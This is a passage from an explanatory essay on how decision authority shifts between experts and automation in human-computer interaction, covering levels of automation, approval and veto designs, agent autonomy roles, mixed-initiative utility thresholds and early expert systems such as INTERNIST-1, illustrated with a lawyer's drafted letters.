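# Automation of expertise and human agency in human-computer interaction

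## What it means for a decision to move from an expert to a machine

In many professions, software now produces the first version of work that experts used to do themselves, such as a contract, code or a diagnosis. The expert then accepts, edits or rejects that version, or chooses from several. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, have examined this kind of change since the 1960s. Much of their work concerns who decides the content of a result when a machine generates it and a person signs it.

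A lawyer has a client who rents a workshop and wants to leave before the lease ends. The lease allows this after the fifth year, with six months' written notice, as long as the client owes no rent. The client has held back part of a service charge because the heating failed all winter, and that charge may count as rent under another clause. The client wants a letter explaining whether and how to leave.

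The lawyer can write the letter herself. She can ask a program built on a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce new text) for a draft and edit it. She can ask for three drafts and choose one. Or her firm can set up the program to read incoming emails and prepare finished letters for her to approve. In every case, the client gets a letter signed by the same lawyer.

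We can split the work into five steps. Framing means deciding what question the letter has to answer. Generating means producing a possible answer, evaluating means judging whether it is sound, and selecting means choosing the version to use. Carrying out means sending the letter and doing whatever follows from it. Research on automation uses similar divisions. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* splits control tasks into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

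| Step | Writing | Editing a draft | Choosing among drafts | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Lawyer | Lawyer, through her instructions | Lawyer, through her instructions | Program, from the client's email |
| Generating | Lawyer | Program, then lawyer where she rewrites | Program | Program |
| Evaluating | Lawyer, as she writes | Lawyer | Lawyer, by comparison | Lawyer, if she reads closely |
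| Selecting | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer, from the drafts on offer | Program; the lawyer can let the letter through or stop it |
| Carrying out | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer | Program, once she approves |

Scales known as levels of automation rank arrangements like these by how much of a decision the machine makes. The table makes the steps look more separate than they are, because generating an answer can change the framing. A lawyer who writes the letter herself may start with a question about notice periods, look up the definition of rent while drafting the second paragraph, and only then see that the service charge is the real difficulty. If a program drafts the letter, she has to discover that difficulty some other way or she will miss it.

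### The decisions inside a draft

Generating a text involves many decisions, even though it looks like a single step from outside. Engineers who built earlier text-writing software had to list these decisions because they had to program each one. In *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, Reiter describes systems that helped people write routine documents such as business letters and weather reports. Almost all of them began with "content determination", or deciding what information to communicate. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) divides the job into six tasks, starting with content determination. The next tasks are ordering the information, dividing it into sentences, and choosing words and ways to refer to things. In one medical example, the software has to pick out the important events in a patient's data, in this case episodes of low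 heart rate, before it can order or describe them.

In the lawyer's case, content determination covers whether the letter mentions the withheld service charge and whether it suggests asking the landlord to agree to an early end, which might make the notice clause irrelevant. Ordering determines whether the warning about unpaid rent opens the letter or appears on the third page. Word choice includes the choice between "you can leave in June" and "you should be able to leave in June", and a client may act differently on each.

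Some of these decisions are harder to review than others. If the draft words a warning too weakly, the lawyer can see the sentence and change it, but if the draft omits the service charge, she will notice only if she already has her own idea of what the letter should contain. Forming that idea means doing part of the generating herself. Older systems had a distinct component for content determination that an engineer could inspect. A large language model doesn't, so the lawyer has only the finished text to review.

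### Formal and effective authority

Expertise is the knowledge and trained judgement that let a person do a kind of task reliably well. It includes the ability to produce a sound letter and to tell a sound letter from a faulty one. Writing a letter uses both abilities at once. Acceptance, which means letting one machine output stand unchanged, uses at most the second. Curation means choosing among, arranging or discarding machine outputs without producing them, as the lawyer does with her three drafts. Some researchers, including Advait Sarkar, regard such work as a demanding skill in its own right. Sarkar's term "critical integration" covers deciding when to use AI, framing the task, assessing the output and fitting it into one's work.

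Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome. The lawyer who signs the letter is answerable to the client however she produced it. Decision authority is the effective power to settle what is done or said, which differs from the formal right to sign it off. When she writes the letter herself, she has both the effective power and the formal right. When she approves a letter from her queue, she keeps the formal right, but her effective power depends on what she knows about the case.

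The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out why the two come apart. Their subject was firms, where shareholders formally control a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives in turn often rubber-stamp the projects of their divisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate must settle on one project out of several. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises more and more steeply. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A superior who knows the values picks the project that is best for her, worth *B*. A superior who does not know them does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice of her own could be worse. That proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests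 match. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term is the rubber stamp, where she has the formal right to decide but the subordinate decides. Differentiating the formula with respect to *E* gives the value of checking. Before the cost is subtracted, each small increase in her chance of being informed brings a gain in proportion to *B*(1 − *e*α). If α is 0.9, the gain is 0.55*B* with a subordinate who is informed half the time, but only 0.145*B* with one who is informed 95 percent of the time. A better-informed subordinate makes checking less worthwhile, so a sensible superior checks less, and effective authority passes to the subordinate although nobody has reassigned it.

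The same reasoning applies to a lawyer with a good drafting program. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency have the same effect, since both leave the superior less time to learn. They also note that thesis jury members who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it. A lawyer who first looks at a case when the draft arrives is in much the same position.

The model does not apply perfectly to the lawyer and her drafting program. In the model, a subordinate who knows nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing, because some projects are harmful. This is largely why the superior can safely rubber-stamp recommendations. A drafting program, however, may return a fluent letter even when it has the lease wrong. The superior also knows α, whereas the lawyer may have only a rough idea of how often the program's drafts suit her clients. She can therefore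 approve more drafts than is good for the client, even though each approval looks reasonable at the time.

### What HCI researchers mean by agency

HCI researchers usually discuss the lawyer's position in terms of agency. Human agency is a person's capacity to bring about outcomes according to their own goals, and a person's actual influence can differ from their feeling of influence. The field has used the word much more loosely. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews papers from the field's main conference and five journals that have "agency" or "autonomy" in the abstract or keywords. Of the 207 papers found, it analyses the 161 that discuss human agency or autonomy, which date from 1990 to 2022.

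Only 58 of the 161 papers explicitly define agency or autonomy. In another 47, a reader can work out the meaning from context, and in 55 the meaning is less clear or inconsistent. The papers often treat agency and autonomy as the same thing, and 57 do not make clear why either is worth having.

Bennett and colleagues found that uses of "agency" differ in four ways. One is whether agency concerns causing things or being oneself. On the causal side, 122 papers dealt with execution, meaning direct involvement in the task, and 99 with decision. On the identity side, 41 dealt with whether outcomes fit a person's values, regardless of who produced them, and 24 with how technology shapes those values. The lawyer who picks one of three drafts decides without executing. If the letter reads as she would have wished, she has agency in the sense that the outcome fits her values, but little in the sense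 of execution. Several of the reviewed papers suggest that deciding without doing weakens agency, but the evidence is mixed. One study of a game in which one player gave directions and the other acted described agency as passing to the player who decided, but also as increasing for the player who acted.

Users' material influence also differs from their experience of it. Eighty papers covered only material influence, 46 only the experience, and 33 both. A study may therefore find that users felt in charge without measuring whether they were.

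Time-scale also matters. Some papers studied moments of a few seconds or less, most studied episodes of up to a few hours, and others studied people's lives over days or years. Agency at one time-scale can conflict with agency at another. People in one study, for example, blocked their own access to online distractions, giving up freedom in the moment to pursue longer-term goals. A lawyer might gladly hand over drafting for an afternoon but feel differently about doing so for ten years. None of the reviewed papers followed outcomes such as well-being or sense of self over a long period, so they provide little evidence about such long-term choices.

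The last aspect is whether agency means independence from others, which 50 papers stressed, or grows out of dependence on them, which 54 stressed. The second view is a reason not to count every use of a drafting program as a loss of agency. Lawyers have long relied on precedents, colleagues and trainees, and few people would say that a lawyer who adapts a standard clause has given up her agency.

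The exact counts may be somewhat off, because one researcher coded all the papers and a second independently coded only 13 of them as a check. The search also missed any study of control or automation that used neither of the two search terms. But the general finding that two HCI papers on "agency" may be about quite different things does not depend on exact counts.

Later work has tried to define agency more narrowly. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers on people and AI systems making things together. It uses "agency" for intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal, and "control" for the commands and mechanisms that carry out the intention. This distinction is useful in the lawyer's case, because an approval screen could give her a good deal of control over a letter, through a tone slider,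 a button for a shorter version and an undo command, even though she did not initiate the letter.

Designers have more often spoken of the locus of control, meaning whether the person or the machine directs an interaction. In 1985 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published eight rules for interface design, one of which, as Bennett and colleagues quote it, told designers to "support internal locus of control". *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) rewords the rule as "Keep users in control". It explains that experienced users want "the sense that they are in charge of the interface", dislike surprises and are annoyed when they cannot produce the result they want. The rule is largely about how an interface responds to its user, so an approval queue could satisfy most of it by behaving predictably and doing what the user clicks, even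 if the program decided everything of substance in the letter.

### The early hopes

The first people to plan for close work between experts and computers expected experts to keep doing the substantive work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) wrote that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers would do the routine work that prepares for a decision.

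Licklider had a small piece of evidence for this division. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he considered work, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours calculating to make six sets of experimental results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that studying only himself was inadequate. He also found that what was clerically feasible had strongly influenced which problems he took on, so he expected relief from clerical work to widen a person's choices as well as save time.

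Two years later the engineer Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described an architect working at a screen with a computer he called a "clerk". The architect enters the walls and floors, and the clerk draws them. When the architect asks about glare, the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still decides what to do about the window. Engelbart listed attorneys among the professionals he had in mind, and one of his examples, writing a memo, comes close to the letter of advice. He divided the work into planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. He placed an "executive capability" above these to call on them in the right order by planning, selecting and supervising.

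Both proposals depend on separating routine work from judgement. Plotting a graph is fairly easy to separate from judgement because the scientist has already decided what to plot, but whoever composes a letter of advice also decides what to mention. Engelbart saw part of this difficulty. He argued that a new tool for a low-level task such as composing text could lead a person to reorganise all the higher-level work that builds on it, though he expected the result to be more complex and more creative work.

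Licklider was unsure how long his division of labour would last. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He wrote that the partnership he hoped for might have 15 years of use, or 10, or 500. He also described a less happy arrangement that already existed in 1960, in large computer-centred systems that engineers had meant to automate fully and could not. Their operators mainly did the work that could not feasibly be automated, and he judged that they were there "more to help than to be helped".

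## How the decisions in a task are divided between person and machine

Engineers building remotely operated machines had to divide decisions between people and computers well before software could draft letters. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Part of the review covered supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a partly automatic system and monitors it while a computer handles the details. They listed ten levels of automation to describe how much such a system could do without its operator.

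Many later writers use the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording and adds the lawyer's letters as an example. The 1978 list differs in detail. For instance, the computer already carries out the person's decisions at the first level.

| Level | What the computer does | With the lawyer's letters |
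|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She writes and sends the letter herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every way to end the lease |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | It offers three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one | It offers one draft |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The letter waits until she clicks "send" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The letter goes out in an hour unless she stops it |
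| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the letter and copies her in |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the letter and keeps a log she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It alerts her only to letters it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It sends letters and she has no way to find out or step in |

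Levels 2 to 4 of the scale concern how many alternatives the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern whether the machine needs her consent before it acts, and the higher levels mostly concern what she learns afterwards. The numbers rank the levels, but the step from 3 to 4 can't be measured in the same unit as the step from 8 to 9.

The scale covers common writing tools but doesn't account for the size of a decision. Autocomplete, which proposes the next few words as a person types, works at level 4, or at level 3 if it shows a short menu. A tool that proposes a full draft also works at level 4, although it settles the letter's plan, order and wording at once. Autocomplete lets the lawyer control the plan and decide phrase by phrase. A tool that offers ranked alternatives works at level 3, but a lawyer who always takes the first one has in practice moved to level 4. An AI agent, a program that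 plans and carries out a series of actions such as searching files and sending email, can work at level 5 or above. Its level may differ by action, such as level 8 for reading files and level 5 for sending email.

### Four kinds of work

A single number also doesn't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore apply the levels separately to acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. One system can automate each of these four to a different degree.

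In the law firm's approval queue, the program collects the client's email and the lease without asking anyone, so information acquisition is highly automated. It also analyses them by itself, working out which clauses matter. The lawyer comes in only at the third stage, at level 5, and once she approves, the program sends the letter. If the program fails to connect the withheld service charge with the definition of rent, the mistake happens during analysis, where she has no part. A legal search tool that only ranks relevant cases would automate the first two stages and leave the last two to her. In both arrangements, the lawyer makes the final choice but depends on the machine's selection of what to look at.

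Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effects on human performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its decisions. They add that automation changes people's work as well as replacing parts of it, and can require new coordination.

It seems safer to use the scale to describe how a task is divided than to predict how well people will perform. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, earlier designers had usually given each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. Researchers hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and aware of the situation. But Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. They also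 want researchers to move away from artificial laboratory tasks.

### Approval and veto

At levels 5 and 6, the machine proposes one action and the person can stop it. If she does nothing, a letter to a client stays in the queue at level 5, but the machine sends it at level 6.

Suppose the program prepares 100 letters in a day and 10 of them are faulty. The lawyer has time to read 60, which include 6 of the faulty ones, and she catches half of those. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) At level 5 she stops 3 faulty letters and lets 3 through, while the 40 unread letters wait. At level 6 she reads just as carefully and stops the same 3, but 7 faulty letters go out, because the 4 she didn't read are sent too.

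Level 5 can also do harm through delay. Forty clients are waiting, and one may miss a notice deadline and have to pay rent for longer. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a wrong letter or a late one does more harm. At sea or in a power plant, where a fault can spread within seconds, waiting for approval may be the more dangerous option.

Level 5 can turn into something like level 6 without any change in the software. If the lawyer is worried about the backlog and approves the remaining 40 letters unread, the same 7 faulty letters go out, but with her approval. At either level, her role comes close to what David Woods, a researcher on human-machine systems, called a solution filter, someone who only accepts or rejects the machine's solutions.

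### User roles for AI agents

Approval becomes harder to arrange when one request sets off a long series of actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what they leave for the user to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. In the paper's running example, a user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

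As an *operator*, the user plans the work herself. The agent completes her code, suggests search queries when she opens a browser and summarises a report when she clicks a button. As a *collaborator*, she shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it directly. She might let the agent read the reports but keep the hypotheses and data analysis for herself, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.

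A *consultant* has less direct control. The agent leads the work and asks her which literature to explore further. She can comment, request changes or pause it, but she may be unable to take over or freely edit its output. An *approver* sees the agent's plan, but the agent does not ask her opinion of it. It chooses the datasets itself and comes to her when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs her approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off-switch.

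The choice of format for the final report illustrates how a consultant differs from an approver. The agent may ask a consultant what she needs from the report. It asks an approver to confirm the format it has already chosen, a casual document in bullet points, and offers others only if she refuses. The approver has a say, but the agent frames the question. The agent makes many other decisions, such as which dataset to analyse, without asking her. On the older scale, an approver's agent works at level 5 for a few kinds of action and at level 7 or 8 for the rest.

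Feng and colleagues leave open how designers can keep approvers from rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The second question matters even when the approver is careful, because she cannot refuse an action the agent never shows her. They also doubt that approval by itself makes an agent much safer. An agent that can earn money only after a user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

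They propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding approvals, then consultation and so on, until it passes a chosen success rate. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This procedure fits awkwardly with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent whose developers meant it to need only approvals would rank lower if it was bad at the task and needed a collaborator's help.

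*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares them with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which gives the roles to the AI. An AI "consultant" on that scale acts only when a person calls on it, so the person stays in control, whereas the human consultant of Feng and colleagues answers questions from an agent that controls the work.

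### Who starts an action

Levels and roles mostly describe what happens after a task has started. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences whether the machine should ever be the one to start it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman, who wrote the rule about supporting an internal locus of control, defended direct manipulation. He had coined the term in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, each action is quick, small and reversible, and the result appears at once. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended software agents, by which she meant programs that learn one user's habits and interests, keep running while the user does other things, and take the initiative.

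Shneiderman showed a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken far longer. The display also contained odd lines, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed young people from one county who had arrived on the same day on the same charge of possessing narcotics. He argued that nobody could easily program an agent to anticipate every pattern that an eye picks up in a tenth of a second. He called responsibility the central issue of the debate, and he thought that an overview like this makes people feel in control, so that they can take responsibility for their decisions.

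Maes replied that people had more and more to keep track of while the typical user had less and less training, and that overloaded people have to delegate. A student using one of her group's agents to sell second-hand goods could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months. The student set the goal and the limits, and the agent settled the price within them. Maes said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want someone else to fix it. She did not mind never learning about cars as long as help was always available, because she wanted to learn other things.

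The comparison with a mechanic is weaker for professional work, because a lawyer has to answer to a client for the letter, while Maes doesn't have to certify the repair to a third person. Maes limited her case when someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits. She had deliberately worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman answered that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help.

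Maes and Shneiderman each made concessions. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces, that users must be able to bypass them, and that users need to understand what an agent does. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt below the surface, as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, so long as the user could still predict its behaviour. Both had argued mainly from demonstrations. In closing, Shneiderman asked researchers to measure how real users perform on realistic tasks.

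### A rule for when the machine should act

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two approaches and listed twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the machine may start an action. Several of the principles allow for the machine sometimes guessing wrong. The machine should weigh how distracting an action would be, ask when it is unsure, let the user start or stop it easily, and do less when it has less information.

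His example is LookOut, a program inside Microsoft's email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not find a definite day in the text, it might show the relevant week instead. LookOut also waited before offering help, because Horvitz's team had found that people spend longer on longer messages before they are ready to schedule anything.

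The choice between acting and waiting depends on four utilities, each a number from 0 to 1 for how good one outcome is for the user. The figures here are illustrative.

| | User has the goal | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1 | 0 |
| Program waits | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected utility of acting:

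*p* × *u*(action, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(action, no goal)

The expected utility of waiting is:

*p* × *u*(no action, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(no action, no goal)

The program should act when the first sum is larger than the second. Moving the terms with *p* to one side and those with 1 − *p* to the other gives:

*p* × [*u*(action, goal) − *u*(no action, goal)] > (1 − *p*) × [*u*(no action, no goal) − *u*(action, no goal)]

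The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, which we can call *b*. The bracket on the right is the cost of acting when the user does not, or *c*. The condition is then *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, so the program should act when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *b*).

With the figures in the table, *c* is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and *b* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the threshold is 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help may hurt more. Lowering *u*(no action, goal) from 0.3 to 0.1 to reflect this raises *b* to 0.9 and lowers the threshold to 0.5. A large screen, on which an unwanted calendar covers nothing important, might raise *u*(action, no goal) from 0 to 0.5. With the other figures as in the table, the threshold would fall to 0.4 / 1.1, or about 0.36.

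The program can also ask the user. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing what the user wants. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user has the goal and 0.7 if not. By the same calculation, asking beats waiting when *p* is above 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and acting beats asking when *p* is above 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. Between 0.56 and 0.78, the program now asks first, whereas under the simpler rule it would have acted. The program chooses one of the ten levels for each message, roughly level 1 when it does nothing, level 5 when it asks and level 7 when it acts.

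### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold directly also implies a judgement about utilities. We can calculate that judgement because *c*/*b* equals *p*/(1 − *p*) at the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a missed action, and a threshold of 0.2 implies that it is only a quarter as bad.

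These thresholds determine how often the machine goes ahead on doubtful evidence, so whoever sets them holds part of the decision authority over every later case. In a law firm, that might be the vendor, who ships the defaults, or a partner who sets one threshold for everybody. A lawyer may be free to change the threshold, but if she never opens the settings, someone else has made that judgement for her. Their interests can also differ from hers, as when a vendor charges by the draft and so earns more from a low threshold.

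Designers also define the goals and estimate *p*. LookOut sorted messages by whether the user would want scheduling help. Horvitz initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of each kind. If only one message in ten in a real inbox concerns a meeting, a program trained on an even split will tend to overestimate *p* unless someone corrects for the difference. LookOut kept learning from what each user did, which could reduce such errors over time.

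The rule needs a further change to work for the lawyer's letters. It deals with uncertainty about what the user wants, but a program can be almost sure that the lawyer wants a letter and still misread the lease. If the chance that she wants a letter is 0.95 and the chance that the letter is sound is 0.6, the chance that it is both wanted and sound is 0.57, just above the threshold of 0.56. But a wrong letter of advice does far more harm than an unwanted calendar window, so the threshold should be much higher. Horvitz's method can take this into account if someone puts a realistic figure on the harm.

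### Can high automation and high control coexist?

On the ten-level scale, the person's control falls as automation rises. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) regards this trade-off as a mistake that his own textbook had repeated. He quotes a later remark by Sheridan that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman proposes a chart with automation on one axis and human control on the other, so that a design can score high on both. One of his examples is surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Another example, from the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, is camera apps that use machine learning to improve night pictures while the photographer composes the shot and chooses the moment.

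He doesn't want every device in that corner of the chart. An airbag has to work without human control because people can't react in time, and people play the piano without automation because they enjoy mastering it. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX made its automatic flight control system depend on a single sensor and left the system out of the user manual, and the pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill people, which is why some trains have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast.

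A defender of levels of automation could reply that the camera makes some decisions and the photographer makes others. Only one of them makes each decision, and Parasuraman and colleagues had already allowed different levels for different parts of a task. Shneiderman's examples are therefore easiest to accept when the parts of a task are clearly separate. Whether a letter mentions the service charge is a single decision. The program can make it and the lawyer can keep the power to reverse it, but that power is useful only if she notices what the program decided. Shneiderman places complex and poorly understood tasks, which involve creative decisions, at the research frontier.

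Jeffrey Heer has built systems that try to give people this kind of control. *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018), a set of slides, lists the dangers of using automation and of working without it. Automation can be inaccurate, and it can cause people to lose their critical engagement and expertise in the subject. People working without it make mistakes, cannot handle large amounts of data and give too much weight to the part they can see. *Agency plus Automation* (Heer, 2019) describes systems for cleaning up messy data, exploring data and translating text.

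In the data-cleaning system Wrangler, a user selects part of a table, such as a few characters that should form their own column. The program predicts which operations the user might want and lists them in readable form, with a preview of the result. The user can choose one, change its details or select something else to get new suggestions. Heer calls such descriptions shared representations because the person and the program both work on the same account of the task. The user sees the operation before it changes the whole table and can correct the operation itself as well as its result. A drafted letter has no such list of choices, so someone would have to design one, with entries such as "treated the service charge as separate from rent".

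### Dependence between people and machines

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study how people and robots work together, object to levels for a different reason. They think a level describes what each party does alone and hides how much each depends on the other. When a machine takes over a step, the person's remaining steps change. If the program reads the lease, the lawyer has to judge a letter about a document she may not have read, and the program has to show her which clauses it relied on. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to start from these dependencies and make sure each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary.

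Shneiderman cites a related point from the roboticist Robin Murphy, who calls it a law: robots in use always fall short of the autonomy their builders intended, and this creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with people. The remark by Parasuraman and colleagues about coordination demands suggests that they would accept much of this. A firm can still use their levels to identify who makes a decision, but not what each party needs to know. Unlike Johnson, Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or partners, because he thinks designers should make it clear that people are responsible.

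The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questions whether agency is something that a person or a machine has in the first place. Her argument grew out of a study of a Xerox photocopier, which she recounts in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. In the early 1980s Xerox advertised the large machine by saying that users only had to press the green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman had one installed at the company's research centre and filmed scientists and engineers, who also had trouble using it. She concluded that making sense of an unfamiliar machine always takes work, however much the instructions improve.

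Suchman's colleagues then built a help system meant to act as an expert adviser. She found that it could respond only to actions that changed the machine's state, while users had access to far more of what was going on around them. A program that drafts letters has the same limit, since it may have the client's email and the lease but no record of what the client told the lawyer on the phone that morning. A level of automation describes the machine's share of the decisions, but not how little information about the situation the machine may have.

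Suchman's later essay *Agencies in Technology Design* draws on studies of operating theatres. During an anaesthetic, the work of keeping a patient alive passes step by step from the patient's body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and then back again. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon sees inside the body through a camera and a video monitor, and nurses do much of the work of keeping this equipment aligned, often out of view. Suchman concludes from such cases that the capacity to act is "relational, dynamic and collective". It comes from how people and things are connected, so we cannot treat it as a fixed quantity divided between person and machine.

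Suchman's account helps explain why lawyers at two firms can be in very different positions even when the firms use the same software at the same level of automation. At one firm, an assistant may check every lease and flag disputed payments before the program starts, while at the other nobody does. The account is less helpful to a firm that has to decide who may stop a letter, or to a client who wants to know who is answerable for it. Suchman does leave room for those questions, because she regards some line between person and machine as inevitable and holds that responsibilities come with drawing it. But in her account, people draw the line through what they do. In the lawyer's firm, someone drew it by giving the program access to clients' emails but not to the lawyers' notes of their phone calls.

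## Expert systems and the user as a filter for machine solutions

The photocopier's help system was an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's explicitly recorded knowledge to one case at a time. Developers built many such programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and medicine was one of the first fields they tried. Robertson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, lists five usual components. A knowledge base holds facts and rules of thumb, an inference engine applies them to the case, and an explanation component gives the reasons for a conclusion. The other two let the builders update the rules and let the user communicate with the program.

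Suppose a law firm had built an expert system for leases. One rule might state that a tenant who owes rent cannot end the lease early, and another that an unpaid service charge counts as rent if the lease defines rent that way. To determine whether a client can leave, the program works backwards from the first rule to the second, then prompts the lawyer to enter whether any service charges are unpaid and how the lease defines rent. If a charge is unpaid and the lease counts it as rent, the program reports that the client cannot leave yet. If the lawyer requests an explanation, it lists the two rules. It will not suggest asking the landlord to agree to an early end unless someone has written a rule for that.

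MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's system for diagnosing infections and choosing treatments, also reasoned from rules. Szolovits and Pauker write in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that the first expert systems could match human experts on narrow but difficult tasks. Much of the later criticism therefore concerned how people had to work with the systems, even when the answers were usually right.

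### A diagnosis in points

INTERNIST-1, a system for internal medicine from the University of Pittsburgh, stored its knowledge as profiles of diseases instead of if-then rules. Much of the expertise came from Jack Myers, a physician whom other clinicians consulted about their hardest cases. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, Miller (2010) recalls that the computer scientist Harry Pople began by analysing how Myers reasoned aloud through cases. Their first program searched chains of causes and became far too slow as the number of findings grew. They replaced it with the profiles, which drew on published research as well as Myers's judgement. A contributor typically spent two to four weeks on one disease and read 50 to 250 articles. Each profile listed 85 findings on average.

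Each finding in a profile had two ratings. "Evoking strength" measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and "frequency" measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. A third rating, "import", measured how much a finding needed explaining in any patient. The program converted these ratings into points. The table applies the program's published values for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, to an imaginary patient.

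| Finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recent drinking | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Mallory bodies (protein deposits) in a liver sample | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| No fever, though most patients have one | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| A symptom the disease does not explain | Import 3 | −10 |
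| Total | | 19 |

The program scored and ranked every disease that could explain any of the findings. It then identified which diseases competed with the leading one, meaning that the two together explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. It chose its next questions partly based on expected findings that the physician had not yet mentioned.

A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. The physician had to translate the case into the system's vocabulary, which eventually grew to 5,000 findings, type it in and wait while the program worked. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test on 19 difficult published cases. The program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Miller, Pople and Myers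 concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### What the consultation leaves to the user

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, who worked at Westinghouse's research centre, looked at such consultations from the user's side. He analysed a hypothetical "computer consultant" and left readers to judge how closely real systems resembled it. In a typical session, the user starts the consultation, and the machine controls the gathering of data and offers a solution. The user may then ask for a justification before accepting the solution or overriding it.

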